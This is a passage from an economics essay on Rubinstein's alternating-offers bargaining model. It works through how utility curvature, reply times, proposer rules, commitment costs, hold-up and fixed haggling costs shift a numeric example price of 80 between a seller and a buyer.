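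Each of these times is 1/r multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio between the two gains. The weight 1/r converts a proportional improvement in a party's gain into the time they would wait for it. For an extra 1%, the seller would wait about a fifth of a year and the buyer about a tenth.

This gives the weights a source outside the bargain they are supposed to explain. An economist who could choose them freely could fit the asymmetric Nash solution to any price between 40 and 100, and the weights would then be just another name for "bargaining ability". US patent cases show how hard it is to choose weights in practice. Courts may set damages at the royalty that the two firms would have agreed in a hypothetical negotiation. Kryskowski and Kryskowski report that experts have commonly given each firm a weight of one half, which some judges have criticised as unconnected to the facts of the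 case. They propose averaging how strong each firm believes itself and the other to be, but accept that putting numbers on such beliefs can be somewhat arbitrary. Under Rubinstein's model, the court would instead consider how much each firm would lose from a delay. If the patent holder discounted at 5% and the other firm at 10%, the holder's weight would be two-thirds. That figure is reliable only if the firms would have bargained as the model describes, but the court could check the discount rates against evidence other than the royalty itself.

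Robles (2003), in *Evolution, Bargaining, and Time Preferences*, derives Rubinstein's division as a limiting case in a model where conventions for dividing a surplus evolve over time. Each party's discount factor acts as its weight in the most stable convention.

### When satisfaction is not proportional to money

The ratio of the gains equals the ratio of the rates only if both parties value money in proportion to its amount. Let u(x) be the satisfaction that a party gets from a gain of x, with u(0) = 0, and let u′(x) be the satisfaction from one more unit of money. Waiting costs the party r·u(x) in satisfaction per unit of time. Dividing by u′(x) converts this into money, so the condition for the price becomes

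r_S·u_S(p − c)/u_S′(p − c) = r_B·u_B(v − p)/u_B′(v − p).

For the buyer whose satisfaction is the square root of the gain, u(x)/u′(x) is 2x, so at a discount rate of 10% waiting costs this buyer 20% of the gain per year in money. If the seller has not changed, the condition is 0.05(p − 40) = 0.20(100 − p), and the price is 88. The seller gains 48 and the buyer 12, a ratio of four to one, although the buyer's discount rate is only twice the seller's.

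The buyer does worse because each extra unit of money adds less satisfaction than the one before. Each year of delay reduces the buyer's satisfaction from the whole gain by a tenth. The last units add little satisfaction, so the buyer would give up many of them to avoid the delay.

With the square root, that 20% rate is the same for a deal of any size, but with most curved functions the rate changes with the size of the deal. Suppose instead the buyer's satisfaction from a gain of x is ln(1 + x/10), which is nearly proportional to small gains but flattens out for large ones. The discount rates are still 10% for the buyer and 5% for the seller, and the seller's satisfaction is still proportional to money.

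| Surplus | Buyer's gain | Buyer's share | Yearly cost of waiting, as a share of the buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.89 | 31.5% | 10.9% |
| 60 | 14.83 | 24.7% | 15.2% |
| 600 | 96.45 | 16.1% | 26.1% |

In a small deal, this buyer gets close to the one-third share that the ratio of discount rates predicts. In a deal a hundred times larger with the same seller, the buyer gets only half that share. Bargaining power in Rubinstein's model therefore depends on both the two parties and the surplus they are dividing, so a party's bargaining power can change from one deal to another.

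The curved utility functions here describe how a party trades the size of a gain against its date. Many economists use such curves to describe dislike of risk, but no one in these talks takes a gamble. Nash's original solution used attitudes to risk, and the two versions can disagree. Dagan and colleagues give an example in which two people divide one unit of money. They are equally patient but dislike risk to different degrees, and their risk preferences follow an alternative to the standard theory of choice under risk. The time-based solution gives each of them half. A risk-based version gives more to the person who minds risk less; if one person's measure of risk aversion is 4 and the other's is 2, they get one-third and two-thirds respectively.

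### Why a discount rate alone does not measure patience

*Time Preference* (Fishburn and Rubinstein, 1982) contains the theorem that lets economists write time preferences as a utility function multiplied by a discount factor. But the same preferences can be written with a different discount factor, as long as the utility function changes to match.

The buyer in the running example values a gain of x after t years at x·e^(−0.10t). The square root of this expression is √x·e^(−0.05t). A higher value has a higher square root, so both expressions rank every combination of gain and date the same way. For example, under both, the buyer is indifferent between 20 today and 22.10 in a year. The discount rate is 10% in the first expression and 5% in the second, although both describe the same buyer.

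On the second description, the seller and the buyer have equal discount rates, but the buyer's choices have not changed, so the price is still 80. Inferring bargaining power from the rates alone would give an even split, at a price of 70. Binmore and colleagues point out that any discount factor between 0 and 1 can represent a party's preferences. Economists can therefore choose utility functions that give both parties the same factor, and the price is then the unweighted Nash solution for those functions. In the example, the price that maximises (p − 40)·√(100 − p) is also 80.

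The table separates buyers who really differ from buyers who only appear to. In every case, the seller has a 5% discount rate and values money in proportion to its amount.

| Buyer's satisfaction from a gain of x | Buyer's discount rate | Gain in a year that matches 20 today | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 10% | 22.10 | 80 |
| √x | 5% | 22.10 | 80 |
| x² | 20% | 22.10 | 80 |
| √x | 10% | 24.43 | 88 |
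| x | 20% | 24.43 | 88 |

The first three rows describe one buyer, and the last two describe another who needs more money to accept a delay. The discount rate doesn't distinguish them, since rates of 10% and 20% appear in both groups.

The parties can be told apart by the amount of money each would give up to avoid a delay, which is r·u(x)/u′(x) per unit of time. Representing the same buyer's preferences with the square root of u halves r and doubles u(x)/u′(x), so this amount stays the same. The equal-loss condition therefore holds whichever utility functions represent the parties' preferences. The ratio of discount rates equals the ratio of gains only after an economist has fixed the utility functions, as the running example does by making them proportional to money. That choice suits a firm that can borrow and lend freely at a market interest rate, because the firm can convert any delayed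 sum into a sum today at that rate. It is less suitable for a household selling its only house.

Other kinds of choices could reveal which description is right. Dagan and colleagues consider people who choose between benefits that continue over time, such as one level of income until a certain date and another from then on. In their model, two utility functions that describe the same person can differ only in scale and starting point, which rules out taking a square root. For example, one person might value income proportionally and discount at 10%, while another values its square root and discounts at 5%. Both would value 20 a year forever, starting in 6.9 years, the same as 10 a year forever, starting now. But they disagree about 20 a year that starts now and stops after 6.9 years. The first person values it the same as 10 a year forever, and the second values it the same as only 1.7 a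 year forever. Bargaining over a single sale never involves a choice like this, so these two people would make and accept the same offers.

A weaker statement about patience needs no utility function. One possible buyer is at least as patient as another if, whenever the first would take a smaller gain now over a larger one next round, the second would too. Binmore and colleagues report Rubinstein's proof that a party never does worse in equilibrium with the more patient preferences. This result compares two possible buyers facing the same seller and gives only the direction in which the price moves. To predict a price of 80, an economist also has to know how much money each party would give up to avoid waiting.

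## How much of the power comes from the rules of the talks?

A party's loss from refusing an offer depends on how much it dislikes waiting and how long it has to wait. The price of 80 applies when the parties take turns making offers and both wait equally long. With other rules, the same seller and buyer could agree on almost any price from 40 to 100.

### Faster replies

Suppose the seller needs a time Δ_S to make a counteroffer after refusing the buyer's price, and the buyer needs Δ_B. When a party decides whether to refuse, only its own delay matters, so the two indifference conditions become

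v − p_S = e^(−r_BΔ_B)(v − p_B) and p_B − c = e^(−r_SΔ_S)(p_S − c).

These are the earlier equations with a separate Δ for each party, and the same algebra solves them. If both reply times shrink in a fixed proportion, the seller's share approaches

r_BΔ_B/(r_SΔ_S + r_BΔ_B).

In the price formula, each party's discount rate appears only multiplied by that party's reply time, so replying twice as fast helps a party exactly as much as halving its discount rate. If the seller takes two days to reply and the buyer takes one, the buyer's faster replies cancel out the seller's greater patience and the price is 70. If the seller takes a week and the buyer still takes one day, the price is 53.33.

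Reply times of two minutes and one minute would also give 70, although both delays are too short to matter noticeably to either side. This complicates the argument that rounds should be very short because bargainers want to counter at once. If both sides reply as fast as they can, the price still depends on the ratio of their fastest times, however short those times are. The price is 80 only if reply times are equal as well as short. A company whose board must approve every offer would therefore do worse against an owner who decides alone than you would predict from their discount rates.

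### Who gets to make the offer

Now suppose chance decides who makes the offer in each round. It picks the seller with probability π_S and the buyer with probability π_B, which add up to 1. Let W_S and W_B be the gains the seller and buyer expect before the draw.

1. A party that refuses an offer waits a round for a new draw. The seller's offer therefore leaves the buyer δ_B W_B, and the buyer's offer leaves the seller δ_S W_S.
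2. Averaging over the draw gives W_S = π_S[(v − c) − δ_B W_B] + π_B δ_S W_S.
3. The parties agree at once, so W_S + W_B = v − c. Substituting this and collecting terms gives π_B(1 − δ_S)W_S = π_S(1 − δ_B)W_B.
4. With short rounds, 1 − δ is close to rΔ, and Δ cancels. The gains are then in the ratio W_S : W_B = (π_S/r_S) : (π_B/r_B).

Narrowing the bounds on each party's gain, as in the proof for alternating offers, shows that no other subgame-perfect outcome exists.

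Tossing a fair coin to choose who makes each offer gives the same two-to-one split as taking turns. With year-long rounds, the price is 81.60 if the seller wins the toss and 77.73 if the buyer does. That gap is almost twice the 2.00 gap when the parties alternate, because a party that refuses an offer can no longer count on making the next one. The gap disappears as rounds get shorter, but each party's probability of proposing stays in the formula, so a larger share of the turns is worth as much as before.

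In the extreme case, the seller makes every offer. Let M be the most the buyer could gain in any equilibrium. A buyer who refuses can get at most M a round later, so the buyer accepts any price that leaves them a gain of more than δ_B M. The seller never has to offer more than that, so M can't exceed δ_B M. Since δ_B is less than 1, M must be zero. The price is therefore 100 however impatient the seller is, provided the seller knows what the good is worth to the buyer.

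| Rule | Price with very short rounds |
|---|---|
| Alternating offers, equal reply times | 80.00 |
| Alternating offers, seller takes twice as long to reply | 70.00 |
| Alternating offers, seller takes seven times as long | 53.33 |
| Alternating offers, buyer takes seven times as long | 96.00 |
| Fair coin decides who makes each offer | 80.00 |
| Seller makes each offer with probability 1/3 | 70.00 |
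| Seller makes each offer with probability 9/10 | 96.84 |
| Seller makes every offer | 100.00 |
| Buyer makes every offer | 40.00 |

Binmore and colleagues leave one-sided offers out of their survey because they don't think something so lopsided fits what people usually mean by bargaining. But Rasmusen (2020), in *Back to Bargaining Basics*, notes that modelers who don't care how the surplus is divided often assume a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. A shop with fixed price tags comes close to making such an offer.

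### Commitments and the cost of backing down

In Rubinstein's game nobody can make a binding commitment. *Commitment in Alternating Offers Bargaining* (Miettinen and Perea, 2015) relaxes this rule. Before each offer, both parties may publicly commit to accepting no less than some share. Committing slightly reduces a party's payoff, with a bigger reduction for a larger share, and the commitment lapses when the round ends. Such commitments could arise when negotiators act for somebody else who gives them new limits before every meeting.

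Only the party that will receive the offer commits, because the proposer can make any acceptable offer without the cost of a commitment. Knowing this, the responder commits to the largest share that the proposer would concede rather than wait. The responder thus gets the share that the proposer gets in Rubinstein's model. If both parties have the discount factor δ, there are many possible rounds and commitments cost almost nothing, the first proposer's share is δ/(1 + δ) and the responder's is 1/(1 + δ).

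Miettinen and Perea work out only the case of equal patience but note that their analysis extends to unequal patience. Let q_S be the price when the seller makes the offer and q_B the price when the buyer does. If commitments cost almost nothing, a buyer facing the seller's offer can hold the seller to what waiting is worth to the seller, so q_S − c = δ_S(q_B − c). Likewise, when the buyer makes the offer, v − q_B = δ_B(v − q_S). These are Rubinstein's two equations with the prices exchanged. With year-long rounds, the price is 78.99 if the seller makes the first offer and 80.99 if the buyer does. Both prices still approach 80 as rounds get shorter, so the commitments shift the advantage from the proposer to the responder without changing the reward for patience.

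Other versions of the rule matter more. If the parties could commit only in the first round, a buyer hearing the seller's opening offer could hold the price down to 77.09. If there were only one round, the buyer could commit to paying no more than 40, and making a take-it-or-leave-it offer would gain the seller nothing. The cost of committing also has to be very small. Miettinen and Perea assume it is less than a fraction 1 − δ of the amount committed, or about 0.014% for a party with a 5% discount rate and daily offers. In earlier models by Miettinen and Tore Ellingsen, where commitments can outlast a round, both sides try to commit, and their incompatible positions can delay agreement.

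In Dutta's *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* (2023), both parties name their demands at the same time instead of taking turns. If the demands are incompatible, each party decides whether to stick to its own or accept the other's. If both stick, they make new demands in the next round. A party that backs down suffers a penalty that grows with the amount it concedes. For example, a politician who retreats from a public demand may lose votes, and a union official may lose their job. Dutta also counts loss of face as a penalty.

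To see how these costs limit the price, suppose that rounds last a year, that each unit conceded costs either party one unit, and that both expect to trade at 99. The buyer offers 98 instead. If the seller backs down, the seller gains 58 less a cost of 1, or 57. If neither side backs down, the seller gains 59 a year later, which is worth only 56.12 today. The seller will therefore back down if the buyer does not. The buyer will not, because a seller who demands nearly everything leaves the buyer no reason to concede: backing down would yield a gain of 1 less a cost of 1. So 99 cannot be an equilibrium price.

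Less extreme prices can survive. Let k_S and k_B be the cost to each party of conceding one unit. Dutta considers parties who know each other well enough to avoid any outcome that both would want to replace. They agree at once, at a price within a range. With very short rounds and the example's discount rates, the range is 70 to 88 if both costs are 1, 78.71 to 81.25 if both are 10, and 79.87 to 80.13 if both are 100. As the costs grow in a fixed proportion, the range shrinks to one price, at which

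(p − c)/(v − p) = (k_S/k_B) × (r_B/r_S).

The price is 80 when conceding costs both parties the same, and 70 when it costs the buyer twice as much as the seller. A higher cost of conceding is an advantage here, as Schelling argued. In equilibrium the demands are compatible from the start, so neither party incurs this cost. Conceding must still be possible, because if neither party could ever back down, any division could be an equilibrium.

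The patience ratio therefore appears in a game without alternating offers, though the two models sometimes predict different splits. Dutta borrows an example from the economist Ehud Kalai in which two players with equal patience and equal concession costs per chip divide 100 chips. If each chip is worth a dollar to both, they get 50 chips each. If the first player can cash each chip for three dollars, that player gets only 25 chips, and both end up with 75 dollars. The chips are worth more to the first player, but the concession cost per chip hasn't changed, so that player backs down more readily. In Rubinstein's model with very short rounds, the players would still get 50 chips each, because tripling the value of every chip doesn't change how a player trades chips against time.

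### Where more than one price survives

When prices can't vary finely, the range of possible agreements depends on the smallest price step, g. Suppose that both parties always name the same price p and refuse anything worse. The buyer is right to refuse p + g if waiting a round for p costs no more than g. The seller's refusal of p − g has to pass the same test. The two conditions are

(1 − δ_B)(v − p) ≤ g and (1 − δ_S)(p − c) ≤ g.

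Every price that meets both conditions is a subgame-perfect outcome. With daily offers and price steps of 0.01, the seller's condition holds at every price in the range and the buyer's holds from 63.50 upward, so the parties could agree on any price from 63.50 to 100. If offers come more often than about every 14.6 hours, the lower limit falls to 40. The limiting price of 80 therefore requires the price steps to shrink faster than the cost of a round. Binmore and colleagues report that when two people divide a dollar in whole cents, any division can be a subgame-perfect outcome if their common discount factor is above 0.99.

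Adding a third party causes a more serious problem, which remains even when money is perfectly divisible. In an example by the economist Avner Shaked, presented by Binmore and colleagues, three people take turns proposing how to divide a sum. The other two answer one after the other, and both must accept. If either refuses, the next person proposes a division one round later. Shaked showed that if all three have the same discount factor and it is at least one half, any division can be agreed immediately in a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

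Suppose the sale also needs a landlord's consent, so that the seller, the buyer and the landlord divide the surplus of 60. For simplicity, all three have a discount factor of 0.95. Suppose they all expect the seller and the buyer to get 10 each and the landlord to get 40. The following expectations make it unprofitable for any of them to try to get more.

- If the seller proposes 12 for itself, 10 for the buyer and 38 for the landlord, everyone changes their expectations. They now expect somebody who was offered less than 30, in this case the buyer, to receive all 60 in the next round.
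- The buyer refuses the 10, because 60 a round later is worth 57 today. The seller ends up with nothing, and so would have done better to propose the original division.
- In the next round the buyer asks for all 60. The seller and the landlord accept nothing, because they expect nothing if they refuse.
- If a proposer ever tries to keep more than the current expectations allow, the same rule applies again. Someone else was offered less than 30, and that person now expects everything.

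In three-party talks, a proposer who keeps anything must offer at least one of the others less than half the surplus. If the discount factor is at least one half, that person can be induced to refuse by the promise of the whole surplus next round, which is worth at least half the surplus now. In two-party talks, the proposer has only one person to satisfy and can always offer slightly more than the most that person could get by waiting.

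If each person's strategy has to ignore the past, only one equilibrium remains. It divides the sum in the ratio 1 : δ : δ², starting with the first proposer. In the example this gives 21.03, 19.98 and 18.98, and the shares become equal as δ approaches 1. But the restriction on strategies, which Binmore and colleagues reject for two parties, is no easier to justify for three. Excluding outcomes that all three would want to replace does not help either, as Dutta points out, because every path in Shaked's construction is already efficient. According to Rasmusen, no model of this kind has become standard for larger groups.

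### When the price also determines the quantity

The running example involves a single unit. In many negotiations the parties instead agree on a price per unit, and one of them then decides how much to trade. Dávila and Eeckhout (2002), in *Is Bargaining over Prices Efficient?*, study two people who each own some of two goods and take turns proposing a rate of exchange. Whoever accepts it chooses the quantities.

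In Dávila and Eeckhout's main example, person A starts with 0.9 units of the first good and 0.3 of the second, while person B has 0.1 and 0.7. Each person's satisfaction is the square root of the product of the two amounts they hold. Without trade, A's satisfaction is 0.52 and B's is 0.26. An efficient trade would raise the sum of the two to 1. Dávila and Eeckhout look for equilibria in which neither person ever changes the rate they propose. As the loss from delay approaches zero, A's proposed rate approaches 1.75 units of the second good for each unit of the first, and B's approaches 1.33.

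The two offers don't converge. At A's rate, B buys only 0.15 units of the first good, while at B's rate, A sells 0.34. A is equally happy selling a little at a high price or more at a lower one. B is also indifferent between the two trades, because each person's better rate comes with a quantity the other chose. Neither gains by holding out, so the gap between the rates can last. Either trade leaves A with 0.65 and B with 0.33, for a total of 0.98. About 9% of the possible gain from trade is lost, even though they agree at once and delay would barely reduce their payoffs.

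The more patient trader can also get the smaller share of the gain. In Dávila and Eeckhout's example, A is twice as impatient as B. If the two bargained over complete trades, with quantities included, A would get 0.59 and B 0.41, which gives A a third of the gain. When they bargain over the price alone, A gets about two-thirds of the gain that remains. This is the example's only equilibrium with constant offers, but small changes can remove it. If A starts with 0.96 units of the first good instead of 0.9, no such equilibrium exists.

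Wage negotiations resemble this problem because unions and employers often agree on the wage and let the employer choose how much labor to hire. But the employer makes that choice no matter who accepts the offer, so Dávila and Eeckhout treat this case separately. They also consider whether people could keep trading until no gains remained. That might help with durable goods, but it is less promising for labor, because after each day's work the parties are back where they started, with the next day's work still to trade.

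### Is rapid alternation a neutral choice?

The main defense of Rubinstein's procedure is that a theory has to assume some procedure. Binmore and colleagues quote Nash's view from 1953 that no model can include every bargaining device. The modeler must simplify the talks, but in a way that lets each party use all the essential strengths of its position. Rapid alternation is a natural candidate when nothing is known about the talks, because both sides can answer an offer and get the same number of turns. Going first is worth almost nothing, so any inequality in the model's prediction comes from a difference in patience.

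Nash's criterion can also count against alternating offers. If one side can reply within an hour while the other must call a board meeting, the faster side has an advantage that a model with equal reply times leaves out. Alternating offers also leave out the advantage of a retailer that sets prices for thousands of customers and hears no counteroffers. Equal treatment is a reasonable assumption for two people haggling face to face, but it is inaccurate in these cases.

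A procedure can also treat both parties equally and give patience no role. In Rasmusen's own model, two parties each choose how tough to be. Toughness raises a party's share but also the chance that the talks collapse. The party with the larger share has more to lose from a collapse, so it has less reason to be tough, which pushes two otherwise identical parties toward equal shares. Discount rates don't enter the basic version, so the price in the example would be 70.

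The predicted effect of a change in patience holds under more of these variations than the predicted price of 80. With unequal reply times, a random proposer, Miettinen and Perea's nearly costless commitments or Dutta's high concession costs, doubling the buyer's discount rate doubles the ratio of the seller's gain to the buyer's, as long as rounds are short and the rest of the procedure stays the same. The rules multiply that ratio by a separate factor, which is 1 under rapid alternation. An economist who knows only the discount rates can therefore predict how the price responds to a change in patience more reliably than the price itself. But the predicted response is wrong if one side makes every offer, and unreliable if a third party must consent or the quantity is still open. To predict the price itself, the economist also needs to know who makes the offers and how quickly each side answers,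 which the parties' letters and emails may record.

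## What difference does it make which costs the parties bear?

In the running example, the seller spends 40 only if the sale takes place. If the seller has to spend it earlier, the two parties may agree on a different price or not trade at all. Bargaining can also be costly. A lawyer who charges by the hour costs the same whether the client stands to gain 5 or 50, and such fixed costs can make the model's moderate split extreme.

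### Costs before and after the agreement

A cost that the seller avoids by not trading reduces the surplus, so in effect the parties share it. If that cost rises from 40 to 43, the price with very short rounds rises from 80 to 81, so the seller bears 2 of the extra 3 and the buyer bears 1. The seller bears more because it gets two-thirds of the surplus and therefore loses two-thirds of any reduction in it. The split is the same whichever party pays. If the buyer instead has to spend the 3 on collecting the good, the good is worth only 97 to the buyer and the price falls to 78, which again leaves the seller 2 worse off and the buyer 1.

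Suppose the seller has to make the good before the talks begin, and nobody but the buyer has any use for it. The seller's cost of 40 is then sunk, and refusing to sell won't recover it. Any price above zero is better for the seller than no sale, so the parties divide 100 instead of 60. The price is 100 × 10/15, or about 66.67.

This ignores the 40 the seller has already spent. The seller may object, but the objection gives the buyer no reason to pay more. At a price of 80, a year's delay would now cost the seller 5% of 80, which is 4, and the buyer only 10% of 20, which is 2. The seller would be more eager to settle, so the price would fall until a year's delay cost each of them 3.33.

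| When the seller spends the 40 | Discount rates (seller, buyer) | Price | Seller's gain after all costs | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only if they trade | 5%, 10% | 80.00 | 40.00 | 20.00 |
| Before the talks | 5%, 10% | 66.67 | 26.67 | 33.33 |
| Only if they trade | 10%, 5% | 60.00 | 20.00 | 40.00 |
| Before the talks | 10%, 5% | 33.33 | −6.67 | 66.67 |

In the last row, the seller ends up with less than the good cost to make. A seller who foresees this will not make the good, so the buyer, who seemed to have the better position, gets nothing either. They lose a trade worth 60 even though they know everything about each other and would have agreed at once.

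### The hold-up problem

Economists call this the hold-up problem. Che and Sákovics write in *The Hold-up Problem* that it arises when a trading partner can take part of the return on an investment after the investor has made it. The investment has to be specific to the relationship, like a machine that makes parts for only one customer. Watson and Wignall trace the first descriptions to Benjamin Klein, Robert Crawford and Armen Alchian and to Oliver Williamson in the 1970s. In the standard version that Schmitz (2012) sets out, one party invests today to increase a surplus that the two can create tomorrow, but they cannot sign a contract today.

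The seller must be patient enough for its share of the 100 to cover the 40, which means the buyer's discount rate must be at least two-thirds of the seller's. Postponing some of the spending also helps. If the seller's rate is 10% and the buyer's is 5%, the seller breaks even when 10 of the 40 is spent on packing and delivery after the agreement. The parties then divide 90, of which the seller gets a third, so the price is 10 + 90/3, or 40.

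Hold-up can also reduce an investment without preventing it. Suppose the seller could spend a further 6 in advance to make the good worth 110 instead of 100, creating 4 of extra surplus. At the original rates, the seller receives two-thirds of the extra 10 in value, or 6.67, and makes the improvement. With the rates swapped, the seller would receive only 3.33 and would not make it.

### Contracts, ownership and repeated dealing

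The parties could try to avoid this problem by agreeing on a price before the seller spends anything. The cost is still avoidable then, so they would agree on 60 even with the rates swapped. But once the good exists, the buyer has a reason to reopen the talks, because the new price would be only 33.33. Klein (2009), in *Asset Specificity and Holdups*, argues that contracts can't fully prevent this, because they can't cover every contingency or define every aspect of performance in a way that a court could enforce. A buyer might find fault with the finish, for example, and ask for a discount. Klein adds that the fear of hold-up makes the contract itself costly to negotiate, because each side wants terms that protect it and terms that it could later exploit.

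The parties could agree in advance on liquidated damages, a sum that the buyer must pay for breaking the contract. With a contract price of 60, damages of 30 would be enough, since 33.33 + 30 is more than 60. *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* explains that this often fails because courts dislike such clauses and the parties can renegotiate them. The paper proposes software on a shared ledger that would transfer the damages without a court, but someone would still have to establish whether the finish was faulty.

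With the rates swapped, the seller would spend 40 to make a good that brings in 33.33, a loss of 6.67. To cover that loss, the buyer has to tie the money to production, for instance by paying for materials as the seller uses them. If the buyer paid a deposit of 6.67 that the seller could keep either way, the seller would take it and not make the good, because making it would still lose 6.67.

Under common ownership, there is no second party to bargain with. A single firm that could make the good at a cost of 40 and get 100 of value from using it would make it, whatever anyone's discount rate. Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart built a theory of mergers on similar reasoning in 1986. Repeated dealing can also help where formal contracts can't. *Investing in a Relationship* analyses someone who invests before a series of dealings with the same partner. If both can see the return, informal agreements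 can produce more investment than formal contracts, because the investment also gives them a reason to continue the relationship.

These remedies assume that investment stops when bargaining starts. In *A Dynamic Theory of Holdup* (2004), Che and Sákovics let the parties keep investing until they agree. If both are patient enough, hold-up need not reduce investment. A seller who skips the improvement today could still make it tomorrow, so the buyer has a reason to hold out for it. Some trades still fail in their model because one party would do better to stay out entirely. By that reasoning, the seller in the example might make the improvement costing 6, but would not produce a good for 40 and sell it for 33.33, however patient both sides were.

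If the parties can keep investing during the talks, the advice on contracts also changes. Che and Sákovics (2004), in *Contractual Remedies to the Holdup Problem*, find that contracts that leave the parties more exposed to hold-up can be better, and that it can be best for different people to own assets that work together. This weakens the case for merging.

### When each round costs a fixed sum

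So far, delay has reduced each party's gain by a percentage. Suppose instead that neither party discounts, but each refused offer costs the seller a fixed amount k_S and the buyer a fixed amount k_B. Rubinstein also solved this case in his 1982 paper, and the resulting split is very different from the one under discounting.

If the party with the lower cost makes the first offer, it takes the whole surplus. If the party with the higher cost goes first, it keeps only as much as one round costs the other party. The table applies this to the example, with prices limited to between 40 and 100.

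| Seller's cost per round | Buyer's cost per round | Price if the seller opens | Price if the buyer opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 100.00 | 99.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 100.00 | 99.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | anything from 40.10 to 100.00 | anything from 40.00 to 99.90 |
| 0.11 | 0.10 | 40.10 | 40.00 |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 40.10 | 40.00 |

Between the second and fourth rows, the difference between the two costs changes by 0.02, and almost the entire surplus moves from one party to the other. Doubling the higher cost does not change how the surplus is divided.

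The buyer accepts a price of 100 in the second row because refusing would lead to a loss. In the next round the buyer could offer 99.90, which the seller would accept to avoid paying 0.10 for another round. The buyer would gain 0.10 from that purchase but would have paid 0.11 to reach that round. If the buyer's cost were 0.09, refusing would leave a gain of 0.01, so the buyer would reject an asking price of 100.

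When the costs are equal, the price is indeterminate and the parties may also waste time. They can refuse 299 offers in a row and then trade at about 70, after together spending 59.80 of a surplus of 60. Neither makes a reasonable offer earlier because both would then switch to an equilibrium that is worse for whoever made it, with a price of about 40 if it was the seller and about 100 if it was the buyer. These threats are credible because both outcomes are equilibria when costs are equal.

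### Why a tiny difference decides everything

Discounting protects a buyer who is doing badly, because a buyer with little to gain loses little by waiting. Fixed costs remove that protection, because the buyer loses 0.11 by refusing an offer whether there is 1 unit left to gain or 50.

Suppose the parties expect to trade at 70 in some distant round in which the seller makes the offer. One round earlier, the buyer can offer 69.90, because waiting would cost the seller 0.10. One round before that, the seller can ask for 70.01, because waiting would cost the buyer 0.11. The price rises by 0.01 for every two rounds we reason back, so it reaches 100 after 6,000 rounds. A smaller difference in costs would require more rounds, but talks without a deadline have no limit on rounds. Under discounting, the steps get smaller as the price approaches 80, and the process stops there.

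Most real negotiators face both kinds of cost. Let h_S and h_B be what the talks cost each party per year, on top of discounting. With very short rounds, the condition that waiting costs both parties the same becomes

r_S(p − c) + h_S = r_B(v − p) + h_B,

and the price is

p = (r_S·c + r_B·v + h_B − h_S)/(r_S + r_B).

If the buyer's lawyer costs 0.30 a year more than the seller's, the price rises from 80 to 82. The price rises by more than 0.30 because the formula divides that difference by the sum of the discount rates, here 0.15. If the rates were 0.05% and 0.10%, the price without lawyers would still be 80, because the ratio of the rates would be the same, but the same 0.30 would add 200 to it. Rubinstein's all-or-nothing result is the limiting case as both rates go to zero. For people who discount at ordinary rates, small running costs shift the price but don't determine it. For very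 patient people, differences in running costs can matter far more than differences in patience.

### Paying more than the good is worth

Rubinstein's model lets the parties propose only ways of dividing the surplus, which rules out a price such as 80 + 200. Schweighofer-Kodritsch shows that without this restriction, when the parties bear fixed costs per round, the buyer may agree to pay more than the good is worth. He calls this result the bargaining trap. It is surprising because one would expect a buyer to refuse to pay 101 for something worth 100.

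If the buyer values the good at 100, the parties can name any price up to 150, and each round of delay costs the seller 0.10 and the buyer 0.11, then the only equilibrium price when the seller opens is 150. A buyer who refused could get the good for 149.90 a round later, but the 0.11 cost of delay would leave them 50.01 worse off instead of 50. Refusing for ever would be worse still, because the buyer would pay 0.11 every round. Only an agreement would stop those payments, so the seller can charge for it. Raising the limit to 1,000 would raise the price to 1,000.

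The proof that no other price is possible takes only a few lines.

1. Let q be the lowest price that the buyer could hope for in any equilibrium of talks that the buyer opens, and let r be the lowest price that the seller might have to settle for in talks that the seller opens. (As in the earlier proof, these are strictly the tightest bounds.)
2. A buyer who refuses an offer will pay at least q in the next round and will lose k_B by refusing. The buyer therefore accepts anything below q + k_B, so r is at least q + k_B, unless that is above the highest price allowed.
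3. A seller who refuses an offer can count on r in the next round, less k_S. So q is at least r − k_S.
4. Together these give r ≥ r + k_B − k_S. That is impossible when the buyer's cost is higher, so the exception in step 2 must apply, and the seller gets the highest price allowed.

Equal costs can leave both parties worse off than if they had never bargained. If each pays 0.10 a round and prices may go just 0.20 beyond either end of the range, there is an equilibrium in which they refuse 301 offers and then trade at about 70. By then they have spent 60.20 in total, more than the trade was worth.

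### The trap under discounting

These results can also arise with discounting, because a party with a fixed cost per round behaves exactly like one who discounts, with a suitable utility function. A buyer who gains x and loses k_B per round ranks outcomes in the same way as one whose satisfaction is e^x and whose discount factor is e^(−k_B), at least when nobody gambles. Unlike in the running example, this buyer's satisfaction from a gain of zero is 1 rather than 0, so delaying even a worthless agreement hurts.

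Schweighofer-Kodritsch gives a second example that stays closer to the standard model. Both parties discount and value money in proportion to its amount, but the buyer also gets a benefit ε from reaching an agreement, whatever the price. If the seller opens and the rules allow high enough prices, the price has two terms:

p_S = [(1 − δ_B)v + δ_B(1 − δ_S)c]/(1 − δ_Sδ_B) + (1 − δ_B)ε/(1 − δ_Sδ_B).

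The first term is Rubinstein's price. The second is what the buyer pays for wanting the talks to be over. The total exceeds the buyer's value if and only if

ε/(v − c) > δ_B(1 − δ_S)/(1 − δ_B).

With very short rounds, the right-hand side approaches r_S/r_B, which is one half in the example, and the second term approaches two-thirds of ε. A buyer with an ε of 3 therefore pays 82, and one with an ε of 36 pays 104.

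A running cost has the same effect as this benefit. A cost of h_B a year that stops on agreement is equivalent to an ε of h_B/r_B, and an ε of 30 corresponds to a cost of 3 a year. The seller would also lose 3, which is 5% of 60, by waiting a year for the whole surplus. So the trap closes when haggling costs the buyer more per year than the seller would lose by waiting a year for the whole surplus.

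That requires a large haggling cost at the example's rates, but only a small one if the seller is very patient. If the seller's discount rate were 0.1%, an ε of 0.60 would be enough, and a buyer with an ε of 1 would pay about 100.40 for a good worth 100.

This buyer could also be described as valuing the good at v + ε and getting a bargain, and the model's equations would be identical. Schweighofer-Kodritsch argues that the two descriptions predict different behavior outside the talks. In one test, the buyer names a maximum price, a price is drawn at random, and the buyer gets the good at that price if it is no higher than the maximum. The buyer would name 100, because buying this way involves no haggling to escape. This argument seems right to me only to the extent that haggling costs are separable from the good, and a 2019 experiment by Andrés Gago did find that people incur sizeable psychological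 costs from negotiating.

### The right to leave

A buyer who foresees the trap will refuse to start the talks, however large the surplus. Schweighofer-Kodritsch compares this to hold-up, with entering the talks as the investment. The seller would benefit from committing to a fair price in advance. The result may partly explain why some people avoid bazaars.

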